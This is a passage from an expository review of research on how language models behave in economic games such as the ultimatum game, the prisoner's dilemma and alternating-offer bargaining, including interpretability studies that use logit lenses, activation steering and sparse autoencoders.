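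GPT-4 could sometimes look ahead. In a longer version of the game, it accepted half the money partly because it noted that by the fourth move it could only accept or reject. In other cases it seems to have followed a habit of meeting in the middle. Bianchi and colleagues had it play a buyer haggling over an object. When they made the object worth about ten times as much to the buyer, GPT-4 countered with more than the seller's opening price 41 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent normally. A buyer has no reason to offer more than the seller asked for, whatever it expects the seller to do next.

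### Offers and stated beliefs

Asking proposers what they expect the responder to do can show whether a fair offer rests on a sensible forecast. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and compared it with 112 people from an earlier experiment. The proposer chose between an equal split of 100 points and an unequal one that gave the proposer 60 to 85. If the responder rejected the unequal split, both got 10 points.

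If the unequal split gives the proposer T points and the responder accepts it with probability p, it earns the proposer an average of pT + 10(1 − p). This is more than 50 only if

$$p>\frac{40}{T-10}$$

The table compares this threshold with GPT-4o's average forecast and with what GPT-4o and people did as responders, all in percent:

| Unequal split | Acceptance needed | GPT-4o's forecast | GPT-4o accepted | People accepted |
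|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 80 | 72 | 100 | 96 |
| 65–35 | 73 | 71 | 100 | 96 |
| 70–30 | 67 | 69 | 100 | 96 |
| 75–25 | 62 | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| 80–20 | 57 | 61 | 96 | 88 |
| 85–15 | 53 | 36 | 54 | 81 |

GPT-4o offered the equal split at least 92 percent of the time in all six versions. Given its average forecast, this was the best response in three versions, and in the other three its expected payoff was less than 3 points below the best. Its fair offers are therefore nearly what a selfish player with a pessimistic forecast would make. Lu and colleagues describe a disconnect between the model's beliefs and its actions, by which they mean that it expected others to act differently from itself. That is not a mistake. The forecast was poor, however, since people accepted the unequal split often enough to make it more profitable in every version.

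A sequential prisoner's dilemma in the same study gives clearer evidence of habit. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing, so it has nothing to forecast, and defecting always gives it the higher payoff. After the first player cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated 98 percent of the time. The rate was 100 percent when Lu and colleagues described the player as purely self-interested, which counts against a taste for fairness as the explanation. The wording of the instructions mattered more than the payoffs. After the first player *defected*, GPT-4o cooperated 95 percent of the time with the instructions written for people and 2 percent with a version rewritten for the model.

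By contrast, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, from 2025, offered the equal split in at most 2 percent of replies on average, accepted every unequal split, and expected others to accept more than 90 percent of the time. These answers are coherent and selfish, but they don't prove that the models calculated anything, because the selfish choice was the same in all six versions.

Their forecasts could also be badly wrong about people. In one version of the trust game, a player could keep 30 points or invest them, ending up with 70 if the other player shared the gains and 20 if not. People shared 51 percent of the time, so investing would have earned 45.5 points on average. But o3-mini predicted that others would share only 3 percent of the time, and it never invested. The prompt did not say who the other player was, and the forecast would have been reasonable for an opponent like o3-mini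 itself.

### Teaching a preference with 400 examples

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 solved examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma, each with the calculation written out. One version learned from the choices of a purely selfish player, and another from those of a "Kantian" player, who gives equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if everyone used its strategy.

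Both versions played differently from the original model, even in games that were not in the examples, but neither fully adopted the preference it was trained to follow. In the ultimatum game, the selfish version always offered an equal split. As a responder, it always accepted 40 points, accepted 25 points 24 percent of the time and never accepted 15, although rejecting left it with only 10. The Kantian version rejected about half of the unequal splits, although Lu and colleagues say a Kantian player accepts any offer.

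The selfish version also always cooperated when it moved first in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, even though in one version of that game its stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn about 50 points on average and cooperating 27.5. Lu and colleagues suspect that this habit came from the training examples, which included many games where a selfish first player should cooperate. They had chosen those games to distinguish selfishness from other preferences. The model seems to have learned the usual answer instead of the calculation behind it. Researchers can rarely trace a habit to its probable source in the training examples, as they can here.

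The test was harsh, because replies were limited to 20 characters and the model had learned to write out its calculation first. Fine-tuning can also teach a method, as it apparently did for the small model that Nie and colleagues trained on solved matrices. A few hundred examples can change a model's play, which shows that its choices depend heavily on training but not whether the original model was reasoning.

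### Alternating offers when delay is costly

In many negotiations a player who rejects an offer can make another, but delay makes an agreement less valuable. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed such a game in 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, with no limit on rounds, and each round of delay multiplies the value of any agreement by a discount factor d less than 1.

Let x be the share that a proposer can secure. A responder who rejects an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth dx now. The current proposer must therefore offer dx and keeps the rest:

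$$x=1-dx,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{1+d}$$

With d at 0.5, the proposer gets two-thirds, and with d at 0.9, about 53 percent. In both cases the responder should accept at once. If the players have different discount factors, the proposer's share is

$$\frac{1-d_2}{1-d_1d_2}$$

where d₁ belongs to the proposer and d₂ to the responder, so patience pays.

When both players are patient, an even split is close to the equilibrium, so a model with a habit of splitting evenly will look like a good strategist. The bargaining games in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) use discount factors from 0.8 to 1. If both players have the same factor, the proposer's equilibrium share is between 50 and 56 percent. Unequal patience gives a much better test, because the equilibrium can be far from an even split. For example, a proposer with a factor of 0.8 who faces a responder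 with 0.95 should keep only 21 percent.

Some small models seem to favor even splits. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two Llama models divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. Giving each agent the good it preferred would produce the most value, while splitting both goods evenly would produce 75 percent of that maximum. In free conversation, successful deals averaged 75 and 76 percent of the maximum. This is only weak evidence of habit, because neither agent knew the other's preferences and there was no penalty for delay.

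Opening offers can be equally hard to interpret. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers negotiated a price between $225,000 and $235,000 by exchanging numerical offers. The model buyers all opened at $225,000, while people opened nearer the middle. The paper treats the models' rigid opening as a sign that they were not thinking strategically, but opening at the lowest price is sensible for a buyer if haggling has no downside.

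The reasoning models in *Information Bargaining* (2025) adapted better to the rules. Across 62 settings with known solutions, outcomes for OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 correlated with the theory at 0.89 and 0.85, compared with 0.28 to 0.49 for three models without reasoning training. Two copies of o3 also bargained with each other for an uncertain number of rounds. When the same player always made the offers, that player got everything, as theory predicts. When the players took turns, 10 of 12 games ended in an even split, which is close to the theoretical share if the game is likely to continue.

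A fixed habit of fairness or greed could not produce both results. But the researchers had told the models to be rational and self-interested, and o3 might have recognized the games, since both solutions are in textbooks. When the players took turns, o3 needed an average of 2.17 rounds to agree, although the theory predicts immediate agreement. Both results are final payoffs, so they don't show whether o3's first offers matched the theoretical share.

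In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested newer models in a game that is harder to recall from training. A buyer and a seller alternated offers on the quantity and price of an order for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Each of nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, negotiated against a copy of itself. The prompts stated both players' discount factors.

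The models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. They settled sooner when the deal lost value faster, taking 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. But a buyer with a factor of 0.4 loses 84 percent of the deal's value by waiting until round 3.

The strongest models took the most rounds, 3.25 compared with 2.75 for the weakest. Liang and Xu interpret the extra rounds as a search for better contracts. The strongest models did capture more of the possible gains before discounting, 98.9 percent compared with 91.0 percent for the weakest. After discounting, both groups kept about 65 percent, so the extra rounds brought no overall benefit. A habit of haggling, learned from accounts of human negotiations, could cause the same delay.

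The models responded to the stated discount factors when dividing the gains. These factors accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the division that the experimental conditions explained. The division also depended on which company made the models, which looks less like calculation. With the same prompts, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the gains when both players were OpenAI models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Models that all calculated the same equilibrium would have divided the gains in the same way, so these differences must come from tendencies or errors particular to each company's models.

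## Measurements inside the network

A model's explanation can leave out part of what caused its choice, and a model that answers with one word gives no explanation. If the model is open, researchers can examine its activations instead. Sobotka and colleagues read a model's beliefs about its opponents from its activations. Other researchers have tried to track the choice as it forms, or to change it by intervening inside the network.

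The most detailed attempt is *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that a circuit triggered by the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" stops larger models from playing the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, cooperation in this game is a habit, because it depends more on the words in the prompt than on the payoffs.

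### Two copies of a model in a named game

The four models were Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, where the last number is the size in billions of weights. All four date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Two copies of a model played the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt named the game, stated that both players defect in equilibrium, and told the model to maximize its own total payoff over many rounds.

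Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compare how often the players took each action with the probabilities in the nearest equilibrium, and call the gap the Nash distance. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the players cooperate in shares p and q of the rounds, it works out as

$$d=\sqrt{2p^2+2q^2}$$

The distance is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. If each player cooperates once in 50 rounds, it is 0.04. These were the average distances with three kinds of prompt:

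| | One-word answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 | 0.29 | 1.34 |

With direct prompting, the three larger models cooperated in every round. When prompted to reason step by step, the 70B model switched to defecting in every round. With the private-reasoning prompt, the models could also reason but were told that the opponent would not see their reasoning, and they cooperated much more. Results with reasoning varied widely between runs, especially for Qwen2.5-32B.

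It is unclear whether the reasoning itself led the 70B model to defect. The prompt stated the equilibrium, so the model could have repeated it when writing out its reasoning. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos later removed that statement, but only in tests that used direct prompting.

A distance of 2.00 also looks worse than it is, because it is measured from the equilibrium of a single round. These players met 50 times and the prompt did not say when the game would end, so unbroken cooperation could also be an equilibrium.

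The mixed pairings suggest that the larger models adjusted their play to their opponent. Against the 8B, the distance fell to between 0.07 and 0.09, so the larger model cooperated in only about two or three of the 50 rounds. When two larger models played each other, both cooperated in every round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the 8B's defection as contagious. Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger would produce the same results. Reciprocating may be a learned habit too, but the prompts in the mixed pairings also contained the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", so the words alone did not make the larger models cooperate regardless of opponent.

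A distance of 0 can also be misleading. Two copies of the 70B played matching pennies with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely word, and they alternated between heads and tails in step. Each showed heads half the time, as in equilibrium, so the distance was 0. But the coins always matched, so the player who wanted a match won all 50 rounds. The other player could have won by repeating a side once and then continuing to alternate.

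### Replacing the words

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt in stages, using direct prompting throughout. They removed the sentence about the equilibrium, then the name of the game, and then multiplied every payoff by 2 and added 1, which leaves the best choices unchanged. Finally they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square." The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated:

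| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No equilibrium sentence | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Neutral task, same payoffs | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral task, rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Neutral task, Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The larger models cooperated in 89 to 100 percent of rounds when the actions had their usual names. When the actions were called Circle and Square, they cooperated about half the time or less. The models therefore cannot have based their choices on the payoffs alone.

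This is good evidence that the words matter, but some of their effect could be reasonable, because a repeated prisoner's dilemma has several equilibria and an action called "Cooperate" suggests which one the other player will expect. The words were also not the only cause of cooperation, since Qwen2.5-72B with greedy decoding still cooperated in every round under the new labels.

With greedy decoding, the 8B's cooperation rose from 2 percent in the named game to 100 percent when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task. With ordinary sampling, it averaged 51 percent and varied widely between runs. The 8B had defected in the named game even without the sentence about the equilibrium, so it probably recognized the prisoner's dilemma and gave the textbook answer. Testing only the named game would have made the 8B look like the best strategic reasoner of the four models, because it was the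 only one that seemed to play the equilibrium.

Removing the usual words didn't consistently lead the larger models to defect in this game, as it should have if those words had been blocking a correct calculation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos needed games with other payoffs to see whether the models could find equilibria at all.

### Forty-eight new games

They generated 48 two-player games with random whole-number payoffs and actions labeled Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas like the prisoner's dilemma, six others had a dominant action for both players, and twelve had a dominant action for only one player. Twelve more had two pure equilibria, and the last twelve had only a mixed equilibrium. Each pair of copies again played 50 rounds.

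With ordinary sampling, Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42 percent of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17 percent, the 8B in 8 percent and the 70B in none. Greedy decoding raised these figures to 54, 27, 46 and 4 percent. The 0.1 threshold is strict for players who have to learn during the game, because if one player chooses wrongly in the first four rounds and perfectly in the other 46, the distance is 0.11.

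Qwen2.5-72B did well where each player had a dominant action. As first player, it cooperated in at most 1 percent of rounds in each of the six dilemmas, and it was within about 0.1 of equilibrium in the other six games of this kind. It could not have remembered these payoffs, but a player can find a dominant action without thinking about the opponent.

The models did worse in games that required the players to anticipate each other. With ordinary sampling, no model came within 0.1 of equilibrium in any of the twelve games with only a mixed equilibrium. With greedy decoding, the two copies of the 8B model repeated the same pair of actions from the second round on in five of these games, so one copy lost every remaining round. In the worst case, that copy fell 391 points behind.

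Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute the lack of equilibrium play to suppression by a word-triggered circuit "rather than missing competence." That could be true of Qwen2.5-72B in games with dominant actions, but it doesn't fit the 70B model, which came close to an equilibrium in at most 4 percent of the new games even though the trigger words had been removed.

### Reading the choice layer by layer

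The argument for a circuit depends on measurements inside the network. A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, 32 in Llama-3-8B. Each layer updates a list of numbers called the residual stream, and a final step converts the list into a probability for every possible next word. A method called the logit lens applies this final step after an earlier layer to show which word would be most probable if the remaining layers did nothing.

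Lekeas and Stamatopoulos considered only the two action words. If "Cooperate" has a probability of 2 percent at some layer and "Defect" 3 percent, the reading is 0.4. In the 8B, the readings leaned toward defecting for about three-quarters of the layers, rose to 0.952 at layer 30, and ended at 0.393. The two other models they examined also had a late surge:

| | Highest late reading | Final reading | Nash distance, one-word answer | Nash distance, step-by-step reasoning |
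|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.952 | 0.393 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.970 | 0.821 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.970 | 0.589 | 2.00 | 0.29 |

They interpret the surge as an override that pushes the model toward cooperation, and the drop at the end as a correction. They say the final readings put the models in the same order as their play with step-by-step reasoning. But this depends on describing the 70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when on their own scale 0.00 means that both players always defected. The model with the most cooperative reading therefore cooperated least, so the two orders don't match.

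The readings fit the models' behavior under direct prompting better, since the 8B model has the lowest reading and was the only one that defected. However, the lens prompts used the step-by-step style. A match across only three models would be weak evidence anyway, because three readings fall into any given order one time in six by chance.

The prompts also differed from those in the games by leaving out the special formatting that marks a chat and using invented histories in which the opponent defected for fifty rounds. The 70B's final reading was still 0.821 in favor of cooperating, although in real games with direct prompting it stopped cooperating with the 8B after two or three rounds.

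Another problem is that the reading compares the words for the two actions at a point where the 8B model was not about to write either one. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let it continue, it began "Please respond with your answer. I". It might have ranked the two words differently after reasoning.

The middle layers are the hardest to interpret. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for some models. Even where it seems to work, the lens decodes every layer as if it were the last, although different layers may represent the same feature differently. A prediction of "Defect" at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the network first computes the equilibrium and later overrides it.

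### Before instruction tuning

Li and Shirado suspected that training on human feedback makes models cooperative. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared the 8B model with its base version, which has only had pre-training. In the base model, the reading in favor of cooperating rose earlier, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high through the last layer. The later chatbot training apparently restrained the tendency to cooperate instead of creating it.

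Liu and colleagues' comparison of seven model families supports the same conclusion, although their pre-trained models may have been choosing at random. The base 8B's high reading could also reflect a preference for the word "Cooperate" that is unrelated to the game. The 8B comparison covers only one model and used randomly drawn prompts that the researchers have since replaced. It is evidence that the preference for the word existed before instruction tuning, but much weaker evidence about cooperation in general.

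### Steering and clamping

Reading activations cannot show what causes a choice, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed them. They had found a direction in the 8B's activations, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list of numbers, that they associated with cooperating. They computed it from the difference between average activations on contrasting prompts. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, their two methods are

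$$\text{steering:}\quad h'=h+\alpha v$$

$$\text{clamping:}\quad h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v+c\,v$$

Steering moves the activations a fixed distance along the direction v, while clamping sets their position along v to a fixed value, regardless of where they started. If the activations lie 4 units along v, steering by 10 moves them to 14, while clamping at 10 moves them to 10.

Steering by −5 at three layers lowered the reading in favor of cooperating from 0.393 to 0.005. Steering by +5 raised it only to 0.509. Steering by +10 raised it to 0.821, but by then the model's text was already breaking down. Clamping a single layer at the last position in the prompt moved the reading steadily from 0.000 at a setting of −30 to 0.925 at +30, and the text stayed fluent.

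This setting appears to control the choice, but the evidence has two large gaps. First, changing the setting shifted the comparison between two words, but the researchers did not show that it changed play in a game. At +30, the model continued with "Please make a decision, and we", which contains no choice.

The second is that other directions had similar effects. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos recomputed the direction from three fresh sets of prompts, the new directions agreed closely with one another but were unrelated to the original. These are the readings in favor of cooperating when they clamped the 8B along each direction:

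| Direction | Clamped at −30 | Clamped at +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Three recomputed directions | 0.020 to 0.048 | 0.081 to 0.506 |
| First random direction | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Second random direction | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Third random direction | 0.858 | 0.038 |

The original direction has the largest effect, but its contrast with two of the three random directions is much smaller than the claim of a single privileged direction suggests. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat the random directions as erratic, partly because they push the wrong way. However, the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so it can be reversed. Reversing the third one would give a range from 0.038 to 0.858, almost as wide as the original direction's.

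*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that very different directions shifted behavior in the same way in tests on two models, so a successful intervention did not show which concept a direction represents. The original direction for the 8B model illustrates this problem. Pushing along it made the model favor the hare in the stag hunt, although hunting the stag is the cooperative choice, and had no reliable effect in matching pennies. The direction is therefore very unlikely to represent a general preference for cooperation.

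### Changing activations during play

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, closed the first of these gaps by changing the activations while models were playing. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and called the actions A and B, so the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" could not affect play. Copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, the stag hunt or a harmony game (where A gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does).

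Without those words, some models showed a different habit, switching actions from one round to the next. Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 94 percent of cases and Granite 3.3 8B in 92 percent. Even in the harmony game, two copies of a model often switched together, alternating between the best result, worth 5 to each, and the worst, worth 0. They averaged 2.5 per round when they could have earned 5 by staying with A. Comparing payoffs would not produce this pattern. Copying the opponent's last move would not produce it either, because two copiers that start with the same action never change.

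Letting the players exchange one-sentence messages before each round reduced switching across the four models from 64 to 19 percent. The researchers then looked for a direction that separated activations after messages about mutual benefit from those after messages about putting oneself first. In the prisoner's dilemma, they removed this direction by clamping it at 0 each time the model chose. Doing this at layer 22 of Qwen raised switching from 6 to 70 percent.

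The models continued to play with their altered choices, so the result shows an effect on whole games. Qwen still chose with high confidence in each round but kept switching actions between rounds. Lorè and colleagues did not remove random directions for comparison, so removing a direction unrelated to the messages might also have restored the alternation. The two kinds of message also favored different actions, so the direction may represent an action rather than concern for the other player.

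### Generosity, acceptance and risk

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen 2.5-7B using a direction for altruism computed from its answers to moral dilemmas unrelated to game theory. In the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of $100 to give to another who has no say, steering toward altruism raised the average gift from $15 to $55. Steering away from altruism had little effect, and doing so strongly increased some gifts.

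Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that their override explains this asymmetry, because an active process is easier to amplify than to suppress. But their own results show the opposite asymmetry. A push of 5 toward defecting had a much larger effect than an equal push toward cooperating.

A second direction, for forgiveness, made Qwen's replies sound more forgiving but some of its choices less forgiving. After a betrayal in a trust game, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent less money. Sun and Zhang also found partly separate directions for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it expected from others. Changing only the expectation could test for strategic reasoning, though they did not try this. A model that reasons should then change its choice in the stag hunt, where the best response depends on the other player, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

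Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, examined Llama-3.1-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes it easier to guess what each one represents. The researchers looked for features that differed between a prompt describing a generous player and one describing a selfish player. They sorted these features by whether they were more active on problems that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics, or on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive.

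Under the generous prompt, setting the reasoning-related features to their values under the selfish prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, while the same change to the quick-judgment features reduced it by 1.0 point. Zhang and colleagues caution that their labels do not establish human-like deliberation, so this difference may not mean that the model reasons its way to generosity. Many of the reasoning problems involve numbers, as the dictator game does, so some of these features may simply represent quantities. Steering with the combined features also changed play in ultimatum, trust and public goods games but hardly affected answers to three arithmetic puzzles. Llama seems to use some of the same internal features in several games that call for different strategies, which fits a general social tendency better than a separate calculation for each game.

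A feature's name does not always describe what it does. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) found that a feature that responds to mentions of trust was inactive when the model read a prompt for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Features with no single clear meaning could change how often the model defected.

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (September 2026), Fan, Murugan and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in these experiments, in a lottery and in its replies to offers in the ultimatum game. In the lottery, the model chose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning a larger prize or nothing. A player who cares only about the average payoff should gamble once the prize exceeds 100 tokens, but the model normally gambled only when the prize reached about 125. By steering along a direction learned from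 the model's own choices, Fan and colleagues could move this switching point to almost any value from 30 to 200, missing their target by about 2 tokens on average.

In the ultimatum game, the model normally began accepting offers at about 30 tokens out of 100. Steering moved this threshold between roughly 30 and 60. A prompt describing the model as altruistic lowered it to 10, which is lower than steering did.

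Fan and colleagues count accepting an offer as altruism and rejecting it as a lack of altruism. But backward induction predicts that a selfish responder will accept any positive offer, and an altruistic one would also accept because rejecting hurts both players. A lower threshold for accepting offers therefore brings the model closer to the equilibrium, whether the cause is more altruism, more selfishness or less weight on fairness. The experiment shows how a shifted tendency could lead a model to an equilibrium answer without any new calculation about the game.

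Another interpretation is more compatible with calculation. Fan and colleagues learned their direction by comparing offers that the model accepted with offers that it rejected. The model mostly accepted the larger offers, so the direction may represent the size of the offer. If so, steering would make the model respond as though the offer were larger, but might not change how it decides. They could test this by steering the model and then asking it how much it had been offered.

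### Models that reason before they choose

Nearly all these measurements come from models that answered without trained reasoning. The exception is the small version of DeepSeek R1 that Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used a newer kind of lens, which estimates how the later layers would transform the activations and then converts the result into words.

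The words the lens revealed depended on the opponent. Words about exploitation appeared in 25 percent of the sections of reasoning against an opponent that moved at random and 23 percent against one that always cooperated, but only 14 percent against one that always defected. A player can take advantage of the first two opponents but can only protect itself against the third. In about 74 percent of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in the lens but not in the written reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test whether removing these concepts changed the choice, so the concepts may have accompanied the decision without affecting it. Still, the pattern suggests that the network distinguished between opponents in a strategically relevant way, which a fixed response to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" would not require.

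Newer models also behave differently from those that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time in the standard one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is easier in a one-shot game than in one with 50 rounds, so this doesn't prove that the newer models lack the older ones' response to the word "Cooperate". Wording could still change their choices, since some of them, including versions of Gemini, Grok and Qwen, cooperated when the prompt mentioned a score of their similarity to the other player without giving its value. They may have inferred that a similar player would probably make the same choice, or the mention of similarity may have triggered cooperation. Researchers could look for evidence of either explanation in Qwen's activations, because its weights are open, but outsiders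 can't do the same with Gemini.
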